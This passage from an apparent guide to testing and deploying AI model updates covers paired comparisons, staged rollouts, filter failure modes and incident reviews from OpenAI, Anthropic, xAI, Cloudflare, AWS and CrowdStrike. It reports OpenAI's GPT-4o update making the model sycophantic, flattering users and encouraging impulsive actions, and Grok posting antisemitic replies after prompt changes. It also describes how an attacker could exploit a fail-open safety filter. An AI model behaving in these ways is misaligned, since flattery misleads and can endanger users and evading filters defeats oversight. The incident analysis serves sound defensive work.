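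Newer models are not always safer than the ones they replace. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct became rarer in five families and more common in four, with the largest increases in Grok (22.8 points) and GPT (14.9 points). Text-only tests can also miss a decline in safety. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attacks on the newer GPT model succeeded slightly less often with text alone but considerably more often when they included images.

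Automatic graders make these comparisons less certain. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. A model that produces nonsense may therefore be rated safe or unsafe depending on the judge, so someone has to read a sample of the answers.

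### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, passed a series of tests that did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, so that it not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which the model's memory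 of a user made the model more sycophantic. This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company published no experiment that separates the causes.

OpenAI's review had four kinds of check:

1. Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
2. Experts spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.
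3. Safety evaluations dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
4. A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

None of the checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. The company released the update because the numbers were favourable, despite the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision.

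The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter.

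A model that agrees with users too readily can do them serious harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These figures concern ChatGPT's agreeable behaviour in general, so they do not measure the effect of this update.

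A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the update had trained the model to produce answers they liked. A paired sycophancy test would have had a much better chance of catching the problem. Testers could have written several hundred messages that called for disagreement, such as one from a user who plans to stop taking prescribed medicine because they feel fine, and counted the cases in which the old version objected but the new one went along. Since the separate changes had looked harmless, the test would have needed to run on the complete update with memory switched on, and to include some conversations of several turns.

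OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even if the evidence came from indirect measures or experts' impressions and A/B results looked good. It also planned to add an optional early test phase for some updates, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. OpenAI made these promises a week after the failure and did not specify how strong an expert's impression has to be to stop a release.

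### A comparison the dealer can run

The dealer can't retrain the hosted model, but can decide whether to switch to it. The following procedure needs old emails, a spreadsheet and a few days of staff time.

Staff collect past emails and agree on the right response to each before anyone sees the new model's answers. The set needs plenty of cases in which the assistant should refuse or disagree, since these are rare in ordinary traffic. Staff run both versions with the same prompt, tools, customer notes and settings. If the dealer also plans to change the prompt, the new model and new prompt need a separate run together.

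The dealer should run each question more than once. Cacioli found that three runs per question were enough for fairly reliable results. If another model grades the answers, the dealer should use the same version of it for both the old and new models, because Yu and colleagues' results show that updating the grader can change the grades. A person should read all the apparent negative flips, which in the example means 60 emails.

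**Divide the results into slices.** A slice is a group of cases that the dealer wants to examine separately. The 1,000 emails might divide like this:

| Slice | Cases | Old model right | Newly right | Newly wrong | New model right |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Delivery questions | 500 | 430 | 40 | 15 | 455 |
| Ordinary refunds | 350 | 280 | 35 | 20 | 295 |
| Complaints | 100 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 47 |
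| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 40 | 1 | 18 | 23 |

The update raised overall accuracy by two points, but it recognises 46% of fraudulent claims, down from 80%. The three-case drop in complaints, by contrast, could easily be due to chance. New errors can also go unnoticed in a small slice. If none of the n cases that the old model got right goes wrong under the new one, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For the 40 fraudulent claims that the old model caught, that limit would be 7.5%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the dealer would need about 300 such cases with no flips.

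The dealer should set the criteria for blocking an update before the test, because people who have seen a good average are tempted to excuse a bad result in one slice. One rule might block the update if it wrongly pays a fraudulent claim in at least two of three runs when the old model refused it. Another might block a fall of more than three points in any slice of at least 300 cases. A gain on delivery questions should not offset a loss in fraud detection. Banning every negative flip would be too strict, because almost no update would pass.

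If an update is blocked, the dealer could adjust the prompt and repeat the whole test, or use the new model only for delivery questions while a clerk handles suspicious claims. The second option may be the only practical one if the hosting company is about to withdraw the old version.

Two employees who know the returns desk well should have the power to delay an update. They should read pairs of answers without knowing which version wrote each one, and record any concerns before they see the scores. If either objects, the dealer should hold the update for a fixed time, perhaps two days, while someone turns the objection into a test. If the objection is that the model gives in too easily, the test could be 50 emails from customers who insist on refunds they aren't owed. If the new model gives in more often than the old one, the dealer has a measured reason to block it. If the test finds nothing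 and the employees are still uneasy, a named person should decide whether to release the update and record why. Some of these delays will turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting two days for a better model usually does the dealer little harm.

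## Starting a service and replacing a model while it runs

An operator who has accepted a new model still has to put it into service, and mistakes at that stage can cause failures that a comparison of answers would not reveal. Chemical plants have a formal check for this moment. The OSHA rule that requires management of change also calls for a *pre-startup safety review* of new facilities and of existing ones after a significant modification. OSHAcademy's *Pre-Startup Safety Review* lists what the employer must confirm before any hazardous chemical enters the process:

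- The construction and equipment match the design.
- Adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place.
- A new facility has had a hazard analysis and acted on its recommendations, or a modified one has met the management-of-change requirements.
- Everyone who will operate the process has completed their training.

At that point the pipes are still empty, so a missing item causes only a delay. For an AI service, the equivalent deadline is the first user request.

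### The order of a safe start

AIChE's *Be Smart*, a guide for plants reopening after the COVID-19 shutdowns, recommends recording the state of the plant as found and revising the startup plan wherever it assumes something else. Staff then stop at planned hold points to confirm that the supporting and safety systems work. The guide suggests that one person watch the startup with authority to halt it. It gives priority to equipment that protects lives, such as fire protection, and warns about bypassed or disabled alarms.

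The same approach works for the parts dealer's assistant, with the hosting company handling the steps that concern the model itself:

1. Record the state as found. This includes the model version and number format, the system prompt, the tools and permissions, the jobs waiting in queues, and any safeguard that someone switched off for a repair.
2. Start the logs, then the filters, monitors and approval steps, while the model is still unreachable. Without logs, nobody can reconstruct a start that went wrong.
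3. Load the model, but keep users' requests out.
4. Compare the versions of all the parts with a list of combinations that somebody has tested together.
5. Send test requests by the route that users' requests will take. They should include ordinary emails, a very long one, a call to each tool on a test order, and a refund that the filter ought to stop.
6. Admit traffic slowly, with conditions for continuing that the dealer set in advance.

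Mismatched settings can overload part of a service even if every machine in it works. In two incidents in January 2026, users of Claude Opus 4.5 saw more errors than usual for about two hours in total. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) attributes the errors to a configuration mismatch between inference servers. The mismatch caused the load balancer to send too many requests to some servers.

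A machine can also enter service before it is ready. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a case during recovery from a large outage that October. The system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers brought new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Its checks then alternated between failing and passing, even for healthy equipment, and each failure removed equipment from service. Engineers restored capacity by turning off automatic removal.

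### When a filter starts 90 seconds late

Suppose a larger service skips the second step. Its safety filter finishes loading 90 seconds after its model is ready, and users send 200 requests a second. A *fail-open* service lets requests through while a safeguard is unavailable, so 200 × 90 = 18,000 requests go unfiltered. A *fail-closed* service would instead refuse those requests or delay them until the filter is ready.

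Whether failing open or failing closed is worse depends on how much harm each does. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the filter would have caught it, failing open lets 18 harmful requests through, while failing closed holds up 17,982 legitimate ones. Failing closed is better if a harmful answer does more than 999 times as much damage as a refusal or delay. For the dealer, a harmful answer might result in a fraudulent refund of 200 euros, so failing closed would be better unless a 90-second delay costs more than about 20 cents per email, which is unlikely.

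The choice is harder when stopping can also injure someone. At a poisons helpline, for example, nurses might use a model to find treatments. If the missing safeguard only blocks crude language, the helpline should fail open, because a patient could die during a delay. If it checks doses, there is a good case for failing closed, provided the nurses can look up the dose elsewhere. If they can't, it might be safer to show the answer with a warning that nobody has checked the dose.

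The one-in-1,000 rate also holds only if nobody exploits the gap. An attacker who can overload a fail-open filter can send harmful requests while the filter is down. With a fail-closed filter, the same attack would shut down the service.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service uses a fail-open filter, so a request still completes if the filter is down or too slow, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the usual success code, and only an error message in a separate field shows that the filter did not run. Customers can make their applications fail-closed by withholding any answer with that message, but a program that checks only the success code will pass the answer on.

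A faulty safeguard can also take down the service it protects. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning classifier to detect bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file the classifier uses. The file exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed and returned errors, according to the company's account quoted by Willison (2025).

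Engineers had updated only part of the database at first, so every five minutes it could produce either a good file or a bad one, Cloudflare explains. The network kept recovering and failing again, which initially made engineers suspect an attack. They stopped the bad files and inserted a known-good one by hand.

Cloudflare now prefers to "fail stale" where possible, using the last configuration known to work. Otherwise it chooses case by case between failing open and failing closed. An AI filter that failed stale would use yesterday's rules instead of none. This is often the best option, but yesterday's rules may not cover a tool the operator added today.

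A safeguard can also run but return wrong results. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system's responses failed. During the October outage, the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

Holding requests in a queue avoids both unfiltered answers and refusals, but the backlog takes time to clear. If the service in the example can handle 250 requests a second and 200 new ones keep arriving each second, the backlog shrinks by 50 a second. Clearing 18,000 requests then takes six minutes, and many users will have tried again by then.

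### Overloads that outlast their cause

A newly started service often has less capacity than one that has run for hours, because its caches are cold, meaning still empty. A *cache* stores recent results so that the system does not have to fetch or compute them again. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, only a tenth reach the database, so the service can handle 300 ÷ 0.1 = 3,000 a second. If the cache's share then falls to 80% at full load, 600 requests a second reach the database, which is twice its capacity, and if the cache is empty, all 3,000 do.

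Repeated requests can keep an overload going. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800, until a restart halves its capacity for a minute. A queue builds up. Users' programs time out after ten seconds and retry up to three times, so when nearly every attempt times out, the load approaches 3,200 requests a second. This surge is called a *retry storm*. Even after full capacity returns, the servers keep processing old requests that have already timed out, so almost nobody gets an answer. An overload that persists after its trigger has gone is called a *metastable failure*.

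The messaging service Slack had an incident on 22 February 2022. Nolan (2022), in *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22*, traces it to an upgrade of a small program that reports whether each machine is available. When the program restarted on a cache machine, that machine seemed to have disappeared, so another component replaced it with an empty one. Engineers had upgraded half of the machines the week before without trouble, but traffic reached its daily peak while they were upgrading another quarter.

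Each time a user opened Slack, the service looked up who was in the user's group conversations. If even one conversation was missing from the cache, the lookup had to search every part of a large database. As the cache emptied, these searches overloaded the database and began to time out. A search that timed out could not refill the cache, so the next user's request repeated the work.

Engineers paused the upgrade early on, but it was already too late to help. They had to limit how many users could open Slack, which helped those who were already connected. When they first relaxed the limit, they went too far, and failures rose again. The service recovered after they also changed the lookup to fetch only the missing data and to use additional copies of the database. The component that replaced cache machines made the incident worse because it put empty machines into service more quickly than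 its predecessor had.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied. About 45% of the triggers were hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty deployments. Companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, so the study can't show how often similar overloads clear up by themselves.

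Some of these failures occur only in unusual states. For *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems*, Qian, Fan and colleagues examined 33 self-reinforcing failures in open-source software. Of these, 24% needed a special condition, such as an upgrade being installed one machine at a time or machines holding unusually large amounts of data. A test on a small, freshly started system would probably miss them.

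Past recoveries can also give false confidence. Honeycomb's *Incident Review Shepherd Cache Delays* describes a familiar overload that engineers expected to clear within 15 minutes, but which once became a lasting loop. Honeycomb had already planned to fill the cache before new servers began handling requests, a sensible precaution for any large service. Limiting retries and restarting when traffic is low also help.

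The operator should prepare a way to reject requests, because recovery often depends on it. In AWS's October outage, engineers had repaired the original fault by 2:25 a.m., but the system that manages its servers remained stuck because recovery tasks took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting machines, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had regained control of all its servers.

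### Replacing the weights under live traffic

For a hot-swap, the operator can load the new model on separate servers, test it there and direct new requests to it. The old servers finish the requests they already have, which is called *draining*. Most answers take seconds or minutes, but an agent's task may run for hours, so the operator needs a deadline for draining and a plan for any work that misses it.

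Running both versions at once needs more memory. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and a second version of the same size needs another 140. An operator without spare servers has to take some from the old version. If ten servers are each 80% busy, removing two leaves the other eight with no spare capacity, so a small disturbance could start a metastable failure. A large model may also be spread over dozens of chips, which all have to switch together. Otherwise, the model runs on a mix of old and new weights that were not trained to work together.

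**Conversations.** Draining lets individual requests finish, but a conversation contains many requests. The operator can keep each conversation on the version that started it or switch it to the new version at the next message. Keeping it on the original version is more consistent, but it prolongs the period when both versions are running and may leave some users on a version with a known fault.

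After a switch, the new model receives a transcript in which the old model's answers appear as its own. Suppose the dealer's old assistant promised a customer a refund once they sent a photograph. The new one may apply the returns policy more strictly and refuse the refund when the photograph arrives. Old tool calls in the transcript may also use names or formats that no longer work. Tests of the new version should therefore include half-finished conversations from the old one.

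**Cached computation.** Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In a typical model, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key k and a value v:

k = W_K x and v = W_V x

Here x is the layer's representation of the token, and W_K and W_V are part of the model's weights. To produce the next token, the model compares a third list, the query, with the stored keys to determine how much each earlier token should count, then combines the values in those proportions. Storing the keys and values saves the server from processing the whole conversation again for every new token.

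New weights produce different keys and values from the same text. If the server reuses those cached from the old model, the answers can be wrong without any error appearing, because the sizes may still match. The server must label cached keys and values with the model version or delete them at the swap. If it deletes them, the new model has to process every open conversation from the start. For 500 conversations averaging 20,000 tokens each, that is ten million tokens, which would occupy one server for more than eight minutes at 20,000 tokens a second.

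Operators can swap an adapter much faster than they can swap a whole model. A common type of adapter adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a layer's weights W, so the layer uses W + BA. B and A were trained to work with W. If the provider replaces W with a new W′ of the same size, the adapter may still load, but nobody has trained or tested W′ + BA. One server may also run many adapters on the same model, so it has to label stored keys and values with the adapter as well as the model version.

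A system prompt often contains instructions written to correct the old model's mistakes. If the old model often failed to ask for order numbers, staff may have repeated the instruction to ask for them three times in capital letters. A new model that follows instructions more strictly might then ask for an order number even when a customer only writes to say thank you.

A filter's threshold may be tuned to the old model's style of answer. Probes are more fragile because they read a model's internal activity, and the same pattern of activity can mean something different in a new model. A probe will still return a score even if the score is no longer valid, so the operator's test requests need to check the probe as well as the filter.

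A change to the harness can also disrupt open conversations. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that dropped the model's earlier reasoning from running sessions and made the cache less effective.

### Anthropic's three faults in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

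| Fault | Period before the main fix | Models | Share of requests affected |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Routing | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

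The routing fault sent some short requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, which peaked two days later. Misrouting reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The corrected routing did not reach all platforms until 18 September.

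About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was much lower, because each user sends many messages. Even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, if each were routed independently. In fact the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and some users had a much worse experience than others.

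The second fault came from misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU processors. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. Engineers rolled back the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to the deployment process.

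The third fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token if the model was set to choose its words without randomness. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the code to fix the mismatch, because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

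The workaround had also hidden a second bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. An error in the compiler, which translates the program into processor instructions, sometimes made this method give completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The symptoms changed with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic restored the earlier code and then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. It also restored the earlier code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

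The routing fault took a month to fix. Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and normally deployed changes to a small group first. But its evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

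A rough calculation shows why a benchmark could miss the routing fault. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, but only 60% of those that go to the wrong server. With 0.8% misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, but it also varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A tester who ran the benchmark during the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, might notice the expected fall of 3.2 points. A benchmark sent directly to a correctly configured server would miss the fault entirely.

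Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the live systems and better debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) and was relying on more evaluations instead. His criticism is fair for the compiler fault. Anthropic had a short program that reproduced the bug on a TPU and gave the right result on an ordinary processor. Comparing the results from the two processors at many batch sizes before release might have caught the bug.

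Unit tests would have been less useful against the routing fault, which depended on where the live system sent each request. Sending test requests through the real router could have exposed it, but with 0.8% of requests misrouted, engineers would have needed about 370 test requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. They would also have had to notice that the server was wrong. That is easy if each server reports its configuration with its answers, because the test can check the configuration instead of judging whether an answer is slightly worse.

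## Releasing a change in stages

Test requests cover only what somebody thought to test. Operators therefore release a change to users in stages and check for faults before continuing to the next stage. The common methods differ in which faults they can reveal and how many people they expose to them.

| Method | What the operator does | What it can reveal | Who is exposed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shadow running | Copies live requests to the new version and discards its answers | Crashes, slowness, answers that differ from the old version's | Nobody, provided the copy cannot act |
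| Canary release | Gives the change to a small share of traffic before everyone else | Severe or frequent faults in real use | That share of users |
| A/B test | Assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares results | Effects on whatever the operator measures | Everyone in the group with the new version |
| Soak period | Waits for a fixed time under observation before extending the change | Faults that take time to develop | Everyone who already has the change |
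| Gradual rollout | Raises the share in steps, such as 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% | Subtler faults, as the numbers grow | A growing share of users |

More than 75% of Uber's critical online uses of machine learning include shadow tests, according to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*. The method suits a model that makes single predictions better than an agent. At the parts dealer, the shadow copy of the assistant needs a dummy refund tool, or it would pay refunds a second time. The test also can't show how customers would react to the new assistant, because they see only the old one's answers. From the customer's second message onward, the copy receives replies to those answers instead of its own.

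In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a canary limits the damage from a new version that fails on 20% of requests. Because the version receives only 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. But an overall error rate of 1% may look like ordinary noise, so the operator has to record errors separately for each version. Google advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. It also warns against replacing everything at once and comparing the service before and after, because a Monday may differ from a Sunday for reasons unrelated to the change.

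According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a canary usually lasts from a few hours to a day, which is long enough to detect a fivefold rise in crashes but not a subtle decline. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That is a large benefit for little effort, but the other three quarters of incidents require other defences.

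Checking results repeatedly during a rollout raises the chance of a false alarm. An operator who checks ten times, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has about a 19% chance of at least one. Uber uses sequential tests, which adjust for repeated checking. Such adjustments don't help if the operator measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in the A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Harms too rare or too slow for a trial

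If a harm occurs independently in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a canary of n conversations contains no case is

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a canary release of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no cases. To have a 95% chance of at least one, the operator needs about 3/p conversations, where p is the rate of the harm, or about 30,000 in this example. After full release, a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

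The operator also has to find out about the case. If monitors and complaints together detect one case in five, the operator needs about 150,000 conversations for the same 95% chance of detecting at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem at a larger scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They partly address this by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet, and extrapolating from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method works only if the test queries resemble the ones users will send.

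One case doesn't prove that the update made things worse. If the old version also caused the harm once in 10,000 conversations, a canary of 10,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case even if the rate hasn't changed. Detecting a doubling of the rate takes far more data. With 90,000 conversations, the operator would expect nine cases at the old rate and 18 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 15 cases would catch the doubling 79% of the time, and would go off 4% of the time if the rate hadn't changed. A single case can still justify stopping the release if it is serious enough, but the operator then needs to check whether the old version does the same thing.

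A small business handles too few emails to reach these numbers. If the dealer receives 200 emails a day and gives 5% of them to the new assistant, collecting 30,000 would take more than eight years. The dealer can use a canary to find common failures, but for rare ones has to rely on prepared tests and hard limits, such as the cap on the payment key.

More traffic doesn't make slow harms appear sooner. An assistant with a longer memory might save a wrong note about a customer in March and act on it in June. A large service could collect 30,000 conversations in an afternoon, but none of them would contain a note three months old. The soak period has to be longer than the delay before the harm appears, and the operator may not know how long that delay is. As a compromise, the operator can release the change but keep a small random group on the old version for several months for comparison.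 The people in that group have to wait for any improvement, and the operator has to maintain two versions.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of the coding agent Claude Code complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The model's weights had not changed, and developers using the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

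On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which influences how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic added reminders that users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it the wrong trade-off.

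On 26 March Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the server had to process the whole conversation again anyway, so the change was meant to discard the old reasoning once, at that point. Because of a bug, the program kept discarding it at every turn for the rest of the session. As the model lost the record of its reasons, it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the server from reusing its cached work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

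Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt on 16 April, together with the new model Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so the instruction was to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

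| Dates in 2026 | Problems in force |
| :- | :- |
| 4 to 26 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower default effort, discarded reasoning |
| 7 to 10 April | Discarded reasoning |
| 10 to 16 April | None of the three |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limit |

A programmer who often returned to old sessions could have seen the agent get worse twice, recover in two steps and then get worse again. One who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions might have noticed nothing until 16 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. The length limit arrived on the same day as a new model, so anyone who switched models that day and compared the agent before and after would have seen the combined effect of both changes.

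The bug that discarded reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, some of whom were using a build for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated changes, an internal experiment and a change to how the program displays reasoning, then made the bug hard to reproduce. The display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

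Idle sessions are ordinary for some users, though Anthropic described them as a corner case. Willison, a programmer who uses Claude Code heavily, had 11 open when the report appeared and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recent ones.

A short canary would have missed this bug too, since no session can sit idle for an hour during a 50-minute trial. A trial of several days could have exposed it if engineers had looked at resumed sessions separately. The rate at which the server reused cached work might have been the best signal, because engineers can measure it without judging the quality of any code.

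The length limit would have been harder to catch. If the 3% drop meant that the agent solved 77% of tasks instead of 80%, engineers would need about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Live traffic supplies that many tasks quickly, but nobody grades the results. A user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) pointed out that people notice a decline when they work with the agent directly, but in an automated pipeline it can stay hidden until several tasks later.

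Anthropic promised soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence. It will also test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, restrict instructions written for one model to that model, and have more staff use the exact public build. It is also extending its automated code review. In a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when it could read the related code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. These measures fit the causes well, except that lowering the default effort was a known trade-off, and better tests would not have settled whether to make it. A gradual rollout could have shown how users felt about the lower default before everyone had it.

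### Settings and data files that skip the stages

Many companies release program code in stages but send settings and data files to everyone at once. These files often change several times a day and seem less risky than code.

The security company CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon sensor, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), its "Rapid Response Content" did not go through this process. This content consists of files of rules for recognising attackers' behaviour, and is separate from the sensor's machine-learning models.

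At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a rule that checked a 21st input. The sensor supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why earlier checks had missed the mismatch. In all 12 automated test cases, the 21st field accepted any value, so the sensor never read the missing input. The same was true of the earlier rules that had worked in live use since March. The program that validated new files was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 inputs.

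CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, on 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online. The arithmetic for rare harms doesn't apply here, because the fault crashed the machines that loaded the file. A canary of a few dozen computers would almost certainly have revealed it. CrowdStrike now sends these files to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

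A prompt can also change without going through the tests for a new model. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account, in which an update to code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July mistakenly added a set of retired instructions to the model's prompt. Engineers experimented with the text and identified three harmful lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts instead of refusing to engage with them.

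The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Testing the language model alone could not have caught the fault, because the extra text came from the software around it. A program that compared the full prompt sent to the model with the approved prompt could have caught it before Grok answered anyone. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, so outsiders can see the intended instructions but not necessarily everything other code adds to them.

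xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. With two changes to the instructions within days of each other, it is hard to know how much the retired lines contributed on their own.

The effects of a change can spread all at once even when the change itself is released in stages. This happened in Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, when an oversized file for its bot-detection classifier crashed its traffic software. The company was updating its database permissions gradually, but each file the database produced went to the whole network at once. The file lists features, the traits of a request that the classifier uses to judge whether a bot sent it. According to Cloudflare (2025),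 the classifier normally used about 60 features, the software had reserved memory for 200, and the faulty file contained more than 200.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing normally again by 14:30. On an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software, the same file gave every request a bot score of zero instead of causing a crash, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots also turned away many real visitors. An operator who watched only for server errors would have thought the older version was healthy.

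Cloudflare released program code first to its employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, with automatic reversal if something looked wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company had not applied this method to configuration.

### When waiting is more dangerous

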